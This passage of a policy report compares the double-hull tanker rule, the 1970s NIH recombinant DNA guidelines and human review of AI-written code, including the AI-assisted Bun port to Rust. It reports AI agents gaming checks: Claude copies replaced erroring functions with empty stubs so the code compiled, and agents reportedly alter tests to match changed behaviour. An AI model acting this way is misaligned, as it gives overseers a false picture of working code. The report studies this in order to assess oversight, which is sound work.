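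Governments gave owners a long time to adapt. American law allowed single-hulled tankers to serve up to 25 years, and the international rule allowed up to 30. A committee of the National Academies expected the largest cost to come from replacing old tankers with double-hulled ships instead of cheaper single-hulled ones. Much of that replacement was due anyway, since nearly 60% of the world's tankers were more than 15 years old in mid-1993. Maritime Reporter (1994), which gave that figure, predicted that stricter checks by classification societies, ports and insurers might force owners to retire ships earlier than the rule required.

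Governments tightened the schedule after two disasters involving single-hulled tankers, a rare case in this report of a rule that became stricter under pressure. The *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999, and the ageing *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002. Governments brought the main deadline forward to 2010. Flag states could let some ships continue until 2015, but other countries could refuse those ships entry.

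Tankers now spill much less oil. Stena Bulk's *Oil spills, ITOPF, and why it matters that tankers are high standard* (2025) says that spills have become over 90% less frequent since the 1970s, although the oil trade has grown. Its author chairs the tanker owners' pollution federation, which collects the data. Double hulls can't explain the whole decline, because it began two decades before the rule requiring them. GlobalSpec's *Oil spills are less common than ever. Why?* attributes the decline to both fewer severe accidents and designs that release less oil in an accident.

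Some of these conditions would be hard to reproduce for a design-space restriction. A large market could refuse products from unrestricted generators wherever firms made them, much as the United States refused single-hulled ships. But a hull stays double after the ship leaves the yard, while a firm could instantly switch a generator from conventional to unrestricted mode. Inspectors would have to examine each finished product, because they would learn little from checking the generator once. Shipowners could also meet the double-hull deadline by waiting for old ships to wear out, but AI developers replace their systems within months, so a phase-in lasting decades would cover many generations of AI.

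### Tankers outside the system

The most serious challenge to the tanker rules is the shadow fleet, a loose group of mostly ageing tankers that carry oil from countries under sanctions, chiefly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It grew quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments barred their insurers and shipping companies from handling Russian oil sold above a set price, so traders bought old tankers and ran them without those services. The ships often have obscure owners, doubtful insurance and flags that change several times a year. Some claim the flag of a country that has never registered them.

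Nobody has an exact count of these tankers. The European Union's sanctions against Russia named 557 ships by October 2025, a rough minimum for the Russian trade that leaves out ships the EU hadn't identified and those serving only Iran or Venezuela. Satellite radar gives some idea of what ordinary tracking misses. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares radar images of ports with the positions ships broadcast through a transponder system called AIS. After February 2022, activity recorded by AIS at Russia's western ports fell by roughly half, while activity on radar stayed about 7% above its earlier level. The paper interprets the gap as consistent with ships loading with their transponders off, and doesn't estimate how much oil they carried.

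Other ships keep transmitting but send a false position. A tanker that goes silent alarms insurers, ports and classification societies, and even a sanctioned tanker needs some insurance and a port that will take it. Port officials can see the ship, so the false signal is meant for distant observers such as regulators and commodity trackers. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) estimates that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably do this. The practice suggests that private checks still matter to these owners, who would otherwise have no reason to hide.

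Port state control can inspect such ships only when they enter a participating port. A tanker can load in Russia, pass through the Baltic and the English Channel, and unload in Asia without stopping in western Europe. The Paris group suspended Russia's membership in May 2022, so the loading port no longer takes part in its inspections. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports that the group's chairman and secretary-general acknowledge the "inherent limitations" of their system against ships that never enter its members' ports, and ask for new strategies and closer international cooperation. In 2025 the regional inspection groups shared more information, partly to deal with false flags and fraudulent certificates.

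Some governments have tried to stop the ships at sea. The law of the sea generally lets foreign vessels pass, but a warship may board one that has no nationality, and a ship with a false flag may have none. In May 2025 Estonia's navy tried to inspect the tanker *Jaguar*, which it said had no valid flag. The ship refused to stop, and a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace during the encounter. French forces boarded the *Boracay* in September 2025 and detained its captain, but the tanker sailed on within days. The United States seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela in December 2025 and the *Marinera* in the North Atlantic in January 2026, after a long chase during which the *Marinera* moved to the Russian register. These operations were meant to enforce sanctions or establish a ship's nationality, and none concerned hull design.

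There is little sign that the shadow fleet has broken the double-hull rule itself. Any tanker of 5,000 tonnes or more delivered since July 6, 1996 should have a double hull, and by July 2026 that included every tanker of that size up to 30 years old. Most of the shadow fleet is no older than that, so most of its ships already complied when their owners bought them, and removing the inner hull would save the owners nothing. Shipyards built the double hulls under ordinary supervision, and the hulls have stayed in place as the ships changed name, owner and flag.

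These ships have escaped the checks that support the double-hull rule, though not the rule itself. Crews fill the space between the two hulls with seawater as ballast, which corrodes the steel, and someone has to climb inside to find the damage. If the owner skips repairs and no competent surveyor looks, a double-hulled tanker can offer much less protection than its design intended. The rule also doesn't ensure that a ship has valid insurance to pay for cleaning up a spill. The rule itself will face a harder test when the oldest of these ships wear out. Their owners will then have to buy more second-hand tankers, which would have double hulls, or find a shipyard willing to build single-hulled ones and a certifier willing to approve them.

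## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: approved organisms, loopholes and a justified relaxation

The American rules on genetic engineering are the closest historical parallel to a design-space restriction, because they limited scientists to a short list of approved organisms. Unlike port inspections, which can cover any tanker that docks, the rules applied only to researchers who took money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Within two years, three groups racing to make human insulin in bacteria had tested the rules.

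In recombinant DNA work, scientists join DNA from different organisms. In the 1970s they usually inserted a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that served as the carrier, or vector. They then put the plasmid into a host, the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the plasmid and its new gene as it multiplied.

### How the approved list worked

Scientists themselves asked for limits. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*. One of the instructors feared that the experiment could make the bacteria more dangerous, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg's laboratory dropped the experiment. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a pause in certain kinds of work, and in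 February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to agree on conditions for resuming it. Cook-Deegan, who wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a federal bioethics commission, knows of no violation of the voluntary pause.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and they combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels:

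| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory hygiene, with work on open benches |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| P3 | A separate area with controlled access, inward air flow and safety cabinets for open work |
| P4 | An isolated building or zone with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a shower and full change of clothes |

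Biological containment relied on hosts and vectors that survive or spread poorly outside the laboratory. The basic grade, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been grown in laboratories for decades. For EK2, scientists weakened the bacterium further, so that no more than about one cell in 100 million would maintain the inserted DNA under conditions that imitated the outside world. Experiments that looked riskier needed more containment of each kind.

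An NIH advisory committee reviewed each new vector, and the NIH director had to certify it before anyone could use it. Nobody had to understand everything an inserted gene might do, because a host carrying a harmful gene would probably die if it escaped. Reviewers would need to understand more under an inspectability rule. A regulator could copy the NIH approach for AI-designed microbes by allowing unfamiliar genes only in hosts that can't survive outside the lab, but chips and bridges have no equivalent safeguard.

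### San Francisco: a vector used too early

Diabetics at the time injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human gene could make human insulin. Two teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, began with the rat gene as a step towards that goal.

By January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian genes. Herbert Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, had designed another, pBR322, which made it easier to find the bacteria that had taken up a foreign gene. Its designers also expected it to pass between bacteria less readily than other vectors. Boyer asked NIH to approve it in December 1976. In mid-January the committee gave provisional approval but wanted more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, which reached Axel Ullrich,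 a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's team. Ullrich took the news as permission to use the plasmid, and Rutter agreed without checking.

At a meeting on February 4, Ullrich and his colleagues learned that NIH had not certified the plasmid. By the university's account, they made no new clones after that but kept growing and analysing the ones they had. In early March they confirmed that they had the rat insulin gene, the first medically useful mammalian gene put into bacteria. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. On April 18 NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, and on May 9 the group submitted a paper that described the work as done with pMB9. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, gives the usual account at the time, that the researchers stopped and then successfully repeated the experiment.

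A federal judge rejected that version later in 1995, in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival team at Harvard, testified as an expert. He compared the DNA fragments in the published paper with those in Ullrich's notebook and found that they started and stopped at the same places, a match that a second experiment would have been very unlikely to produce. The judge concluded that the published data came from pBR322 and that the researchers had kept using it, or its products, after they knew it was uncertified. He also found a commercial motive. In March 1977 Goodman was discussing terms with both Lilly and Genentech, a start-up that Boyer had co-founded, and his notes of a call to Genentech read "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

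The rule relied on researchers to report themselves. Rutter testified that he phoned NIH's deputy director in March "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The chairman of the university's own biosafety committee heard a rumour from a technician in May. The NIH office that ran the guidelines found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called with questions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were by then asking how the group had finished so quickly under strict rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

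The investigations of 1977 ended in "no further action", and the patent courts ultimately imposed no penalty either. The trial judge had ruled that the university could not enforce its patent because it had misled the patent office about the plasmid. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), holding that a reasonable patent examiner would not have cared whether the researchers followed the NIH guidelines. The relevant claims failed anyway, because a patent based on the rat gene did not adequately describe the human one. A firm that broke a design-space restriction to reach the market sooner might also keep its patent, unless lawmakers made compliance a condition of getting one.

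NIH was harsher over missing paperwork, which is easier to prove than the use of a forbidden plasmid. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers "imaginary", had no formal agreement on file at NIH. The agency held up his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months before investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

Nobody was in danger at UCSF. Tests in May 1977 found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations, and NIH certified it on July 7. For about seven months, the approved list had excluded a tool safer than some of those on it. The committee met only once a quarter, and the competing laboratories were working around the clock. An approved list of building blocks for design generators would have the same weakness, and slow approval would give firms a motive and an excuse to go ahead without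 it.

### Harvard and Lilly: going abroad

Work with rat genes required P3 containment, and Gilbert's group borrowed a P3 laboratory at MIT while Harvard finished its own. In 1978 the group's bacteria produced rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Work with natural human genes required P4, but hardly any laboratories met that standard except military ones built for germ warfare research.

Gilbert found a place at Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment, with help from Biogen, whose scientific board he chaired. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with a whole laboratory "in a kit" and working for a month in rooms where people showered on the way in and out and kept gas masks ready. According to The Harvard Crimson (1978), the group failed to make human insulin because a trace of dry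 rat DNA, stuck to a glass tube or gel plate, had apparently mixed with the human material before the team left for England.

Reports differ on why the group had to go. The Crimson says that only Britain allowed the experiment, because its regulations were less stringent. Gilbert says he went for access to a laboratory, and he describes conditions that match the American P4 level. British rules may have been looser on some other point, such as the choice of vector, but the physical containment, which mattered most to the people working there, met the American standard.

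Lilly came closer to moving work to a jurisdiction with weaker rules. In 1978 the company began funding the UCSF work and arranged for Ullrich to work on the human gene at one of its sites in France, where containment rules were slightly laxer, according to Stern. That attempt also failed, partly because his materials were contaminated on the journey. In both cases, the researchers who moved abroad gained no lead over their rivals, but the reasons had little to do with enforcement.

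### Genentech: a gene outside the rules

Genentech avoided P4 containment without leaving California. Insulin consists of two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. Three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so the chains need only 63 and 90 letters, plus start and stop signals. Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles worked on building genes from off-the-shelf chemicals, and Itakura had cut the time this took from years to weeks.

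Stern reports that the NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech's researchers needed only minimal precautions. They worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco while their rivals looked for military laboratories. In August 1978 Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin.

The exemption had some basis in safety. A chemist who assembles a gene letter by letter knows what is in it, whereas material from human tissue might carry unknown sequences, perhaps including those of a virus. The danger was that the exemption depended on how the DNA was made, not on what it did. It would also have covered a synthetic gene for a toxin, if chemists had been able to make one.

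Genentech had other advantages. It wanted a product, while the university scientists also wanted to learn how cells control their genes, which a synthetic copy could not teach them. NIH had refused to fund an earlier City of Hope project with synthetic genes because it saw too little practical use in the work, and Genentech paid instead. The exemption therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but it spared the company the search for a P4 laboratory. Design-space restrictions could similarly push work towards whatever they exempt. If a rule covered only AI-generated designs, a firm could have an engineer redraw one by hand and call it human work.

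### Why the rules did not bind companies

NIH can attach conditions to the research it funds, but it has no general power over people it doesn't fund. Its original guidelines therefore bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later adopted them.

Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years, and in early 1977 most people in Washington expected one to pass. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why none did. The NIH committee had started work and taken on members who were not scientists. Researchers had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and most specialists were coming to think that an accidental disaster was unlikely. The insulin work had also given the public a benefit to weigh against the risks, and scientists had lobbied hard against legislation.

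Secrecy may also have played a part. The UCSF violation happened just as Congress was deciding how to regulate, but legislators did not hear of it until the autumn. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier news might have led to a stricter law, though he also thinks such a law would have been a serious mistake. A regulator that learns of breaches through phone calls and rumours can't accurately tell lawmakers how well a voluntary system works.

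Many companies nevertheless sent details of their work to NIH for approval, probably for several reasons. A scandal at one firm could have revived the bills in Congress. Drug companies would also need government approval to sell their products. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), an article in *Science*, describes steps taken to make large-scale production acceptable when the work had begun before any federal guidelines for it existed. Some states and cities also made their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, replaced a moratorium with an ordinance in early 1977.

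The historian Robin Scheffler (2025) argues that these local disputes over hazards in the Boston area enabled commercial biotechnology to operate there instead of holding it back. *Beneath the biotech boom* (MIT News, 2025) summarises the argument by saying that firms thrived once officials had settled the safety rules. A company that knows the rules can build a laboratory without fearing that the city will close it. This gives firms a reason to support a restriction, but only when its cost is small compared with the cost of uncertainty. P4 containment for every human gene would probably have been too expensive for most of them.

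Funding conditions can have far-reaching effects when the funder uses them. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering his proposal for over a year and rejected it just after he treated the second patient. To avoid a separate biosafety review, he had promised to cut the DNA into pieces so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan considers that change arguably more dangerous and less likely to help the patients. Cline instead used intact recombinant DNA and told neither patient.

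Going abroad did not protect Cline, because the guidelines covered any experiment with molecules made with federal money. He resigned as head of his department. NIH ended several of his grants and made him attach the investigators' report to new applications for three years. But NIH had heard only rumours until a *Los Angeles Times* reporter confirmed the story.

Yi concludes that the commercial races after Asilomar "provide little evidence" of effective regulation. Cook-Deegan is more favourable, judging that such limits "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". Reporters exposed the violations by UCSF and Cline, so both judgements have to allow for others that could have escaped notice. Still, the rules changed what most of the competitors did. UCSF scientists waited for a better vector before they started, and Gilbert took his team across the Atlantic instead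 of using human DNA in a P3 laboratory at home.

### Relaxing the rules on evidence

NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978, lowering the required containment for much of the work, and for the next few years it revised them about every three months. In 1980 it let scientists do most experiments with K-12 at the lowest level of physical containment.

Several kinds of evidence supported this. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because K-12 had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in the human gut. Bacteria also exchange genes naturally, which suggested that new combinations had arisen long before scientists made them. NIH also tested the danger directly, in an experiment that Fredrickson, its director at the time, describes in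 his memoir. Researchers put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. None of the mice became infected.

The polyoma experiment was strong evidence because it could easily have had the opposite result. If bacteria could deliver a working virus, the mice would have become infected. But it tested only one virus in a weakened strain of bacteria, and the full results were published in March 1979, three months after the first major relaxation, so outside scientists could not examine them before NIH acted.

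Years without an accident were weaker evidence. If *n* experiments cause no harm, and each has the same chance of doing so, we can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3/*n*. For example, if laboratories had run 30,000 experiments (an invented figure) without an illness, the risk per experiment would probably be under 1 in 10,000. Such a record is reassuring about common accidents but gives little evidence about a rare catastrophe, and it counts only illnesses that someone noticed and traced to a laboratory.

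Competition pushed in the same direction. The 1978 revision came four months after Genentech's success and soon after Gilbert's failed trip. By September 1979 the University of California had applied for a patent based on the human insulin gene. Many of the scientists who judged the hazards low also wanted to do the experiments, and their societies were lobbying Congress. People who stood to gain supplied much of the evidence, as they had for the boiler code's lower margin.

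The timing of the 1978 relaxation and the motives behind it were consistent with either evidence or pressure as the cause, so a more useful question was whether the relaxation went further than the tests supported. By that measure, NIH did fairly well. It relaxed most for K-12, the organism that scientists had studied most, and kept stricter containment for dangerous microbes. In 1982 its committee considered making the guidelines voluntary and decided against it. It also extended its work to human gene therapy after the Cline affair, setting up a working group in 1984. NIH would have had little reason to add a new layer of review if it had merely been giving in to researchers.

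Later experience supports the relaxation. Cook-Deegan, writing about two decades after the guidelines, found that the feared hazards had "not proven substantial". But the approved list had also made the evidence easier to collect, because thousands of scientists used the same few hosts and each experiment taught them something about the next. If a generator proposes a new kind of structure every time, regulators have much less evidence to use, because they may learn nothing about one design from years of safe use of another. Confining generators to a common set of building blocks would let experience build up as it did with the approved hosts, and regulators could then add to the set or loosen the checks on it.

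### What remains of the guidelines

The NIH guidelines are still in force as a condition of funding. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) states that compliance is mandatory for every institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research. The guidelines' title now refers to "Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules", so they now cover the route that Genentech took. The approved list has also survived, and *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a 2002 version, still sets out how NIH certifies EK1 and EK2 systems. In 2025 NIH began an initiative to modernise its biosafety oversight, including the guidelines. A company that takes no federal money can still legally ignore them unless a state, a city or a contract requires compliance.

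## Human review of AI-written software

Software is the first field where AI systems produce engineering work in bulk under an inspection rule that already existed. At most software companies, a programmer submits proposed changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads them before anyone merges them into the shared code. This rule requires a competent person to look at every change, as an inspectability rule would, but unlike the approved list for genetic engineering, it doesn't limit what the programmer may write. For most software, no law requires this review. Companies adopted it to catch mistakes and spread knowledge of the code, and they can drop it when they like.

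Code is easier to read than a pixelated radio layout, because programming languages are designed partly so that people can read each other's work. But a reviewer who could understand any single page of code may be unable to read all the code they receive.

### How much code AI systems write

Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, reports in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of all new code at the company is "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

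Both companies sell AI coding tools and report their own figures, which depend on what they count. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It calls this conservative, since some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its chief executive had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide share of merged code was more like 50%. Outside the AI companies the shares are lower. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had given a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

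Review suffers more from the volume of code than from who wrote it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra code whether or not it is useful. The company says human code review has become a bottleneck. Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers" doesn't show how well Google has coped with the volume, because an engineer can approve a change in seconds.

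### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

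The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have attributed that existing difference to AI. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. In a hypothetical case where a developer's output rises by 50% after adoption while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated gain from AI would be about 36%, since 1.5 divided by 1.1 is 1.36.

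Average monthly output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, a factor of about 1.46. Because the number of developers also grew, the company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in total. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

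| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Silent approvals kept their share, so nearly all the loss came from reviews with written comments. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and had already used it up. A silent approval can still follow careful reading, since many changes are small and correct.

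For every 100 pull requests that the company handled early on, it later handled about 310. Given the shares above, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people reviewed more than before but did not keep up with the growth in pull requests.

He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature. The researchers point out that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault and traces it. The researchers also couldn't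 assign AI use at random, and they studied one company with an unusually generous AI budget.

The company's target counted the extra output but not the loss of close reading, so an engineer could meet it by merging twice as many changes but not by spending an afternoon carefully reading a colleague's work. The pressure to adopt AI has been even stronger elsewhere. The researchers' examples include Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that dismissed engineers who did not take up the tools.

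### Other measurements of review

Public code shows a similar decline, concentrated among certain contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often somebody other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in the public projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. For changes with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024. For AI-assisted changes it was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap vanishes when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% even before AI agents were in use, so the agents don't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), also on open-source projects, reports that most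 pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. In these projects, outsiders' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of the pattern for code that people wrote alone.

Companies that sell tools to software teams report worse results. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) summarises data from one of them, Faros AI, on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, merges with no review rose by 31.3%, and the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%. Osmani doesn't give the starting level for unreviewed merges or say whether the 31.3% rise accounts for the larger number of pull requests. Another vendor, CodeRabbit, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that people wrote alone and found about 1.7 times as many problems per pull request in the AI-assisted group. Osmani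 warns that both companies profit from concern about AI-written code. Their findings needn't contradict the flat reversal rate that He and colleagues found, since a defect can affect customers for months before anyone reverses the change that caused it.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser, and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Claude model in May 2026 to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

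The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. If a careful reviewer covers 200 to 400 lines an hour, keeping up would take 120 to 240 hours of reading a day, or 20 to 40 people each concentrating for six hours.

The pull request added 1,009,272 lines, making it larger than the original. Reading all of them would take between 2,500 and 5,000 hours, or about 420 to 840 working days at six hours each. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 700 working days in total. Under these assumptions, reading all of the AI's code would have taken about as much labour as doing the port without AI, so a firm that required full review would have lost most of the saving.

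Sumner replaced most of the reading with a series of automatic checks. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then read the guide that Claude wrote from the discussion. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for errors in it without seeing the writer's reasoning. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed. They then kept working until the code passed all of Bun's own tests on all six types of machine that Bun supports. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks.

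Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and that he checked himself that they were running. He says he also compared "a lot of the code" with the original, but doesn't say how much.

The port introduced 19 known faults, and the team has fixed them all. It also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June 17. The programmer Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that was not yet on general release, along with the names of 563 Rust files. This confirms that the port is in wide use, but it doesn't show how well the port works.

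### What the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers can catch

Choosing Rust was a form of design-space restriction. Many of Bun's old bugs came from code that used memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects programs that could do this, except in passages that the programmer marks as "unsafe". The compiler covers only certain kinds of fault, but it checks all the other code for them, and the markings show people which passages they need to check themselves. About 4% of Bun's Rust code, some 27,000 lines, is in unsafe passages. One careful reviewer could read those in 70 to 135 hours, although judging them sometimes means reading the surrounding code too. The restriction did not appear to slow Bun down. In Sumner's tests, the Rust version ran 2% to 5% faster than the old one, which he credits to an optimisation that Rust supports.

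A program can compile without doing what its users want. When Sumner first asked the copies of Claude to make everything compile, they replaced some of the functions causing errors with empty ones, which removed the errors but left those functions doing nothing. A chip optimiser can go wrong in the same way. Sumner noticed the problem, changed the instructions, and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

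Bun was unusually well suited to testing, because its tests existed before the port, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and could be run against the old program for comparison. A new product has no old program to compare with, and the AI that writes the code may also write the tests. Osmani warns of agents that change what a program does and then alter the test to match. Passing tests is also a lower standard than satisfying a human reviewer. Kao (2026) cites a March 2026 analysis in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

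Two of the 19 faults show what all three kinds of check missed. In one, a line that updated Bun's development server was inside a debugging check that Rust removes from release builds, so it ran in the version developers use for debugging but not in the version customers received. In the other, Claude had set a storage limit to a temporary value, with a comment saying it was a stand-in until a later stage of the port. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A person reading that file would probably have seen the comment and questioned the limit.

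AI reviewers find faults that people miss. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. All of those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic used at the time. But the exercise doesn't measure how many bugs a human would catch and the AI would miss, because bugs that people had already caught never caused an incident.

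There is also indirect evidence about how many faults AI reviewers miss. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of these were flagged by only one reviewer. Osmani takes this as a reason to use several different tools, but it may also mean that many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose two reviewers search independently and each finds 20 real faults, with only one in common. The second reviewer has then found one in 20 of the first one's faults. If it finds faults at that rate overall, its 20 finds are a twentieth of the total, which would be about 400. Specialised tools would overlap less than this assumes, and some of the 617 flags were presumably false alarms, so applying this method to the engineer's results could greatly overestimate the number of faults.

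The opposite risk arises when one model does everything. Osmani expects models from the same family to share blind spots, so that the writer, reviewer and judge confidently agree on wrong answers. All the AI reviewers Sumner used during the port were copies of Claude.

### Firms that dropped the rule and firms that tightened it

Some teams have openly dropped mandatory human review. *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, by a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client's team that let developers merge code with only an AI tool's approval. To compensate, the team agreed on informal habits, such as asking a colleague to look at riskier changes. Most of these lapsed within a few weeks as pressure to deliver grew, and the team never prioritized the extra automated tests it had called more important. The AI reviewer was good at catching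 bugs, but it didn't suggest better approaches, and the developers lost track of each other's work. The author doesn't reject optional review and finds it manageable on a smaller team whose members share an office.

Late in the study period, the company that He and colleagues studied also began approving some changes automatically. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, says the product writes, reviews and security-scans itself, according to Fortune (2026). Osmani describes an extreme case, Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. An automatic gate checks his agents' work. Because Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, he understands what each change is for, though perhaps not how it works.

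There is less evidence of firms tightening human review. Kao blames outages at Amazon on AI tools producing code faster than engineers could review it, and describes a ban there on unsupervised AI code. This is a second-hand account, and Amazon may see the cause differently. A first-hand account published by Google Cloud describes a tiredness in which "the team stops checking the machine's work just to keep up with its pace". The team responded with quiet hours, which stopped approval requests from arriving in the evenings and at weekends, and with weekly meetings to share what the agents had found. These measures protect the reviewers' attention but do not reduce the amount of code they have to approve.

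### Nominal inspection or better instruments

This evidence may mean that inspection has become nominal, with engineers approving code they haven't read, or that firms have replaced tired human readers, who were slow and unreliable, with better tools. Human review was never as thorough as the rule implied. Even before the AI surge, only about 39% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied received a written comment. Osmani reports that at Anthropic, only 16% received a substantive review until the AI reviewer raised the share to 54%.

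The pressure vessel code suggests a way to decide between the two. A firm that has really moved to better instruments should be able to say which faults its automatic checks cover, as ASME did for the analysis that Division 2 required, and how often the checks catch them. Bun comes closest, since its tests existed beforehand, the compiler's guarantees are well understood, and Sumner has published the faults that got through. Anthropic's figure of one third is a partial answer. The customer-support company set a target for merged pull requests. He and colleagues mention no target for the depth of review, and they recommend that firms set one.

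That company seems to have done both. When no person reviewed a change, nobody claimed that one had, and an AI reviewer had usually looked at it. About half of pull requests had a human approval without comment, and these are harder to judge because the records don't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. A firm could easily find out by inserting known faults into the queue and counting how many of them reviewers catch, or by picking a random sample of approved changes and asking the approvers to explain how the changes work.

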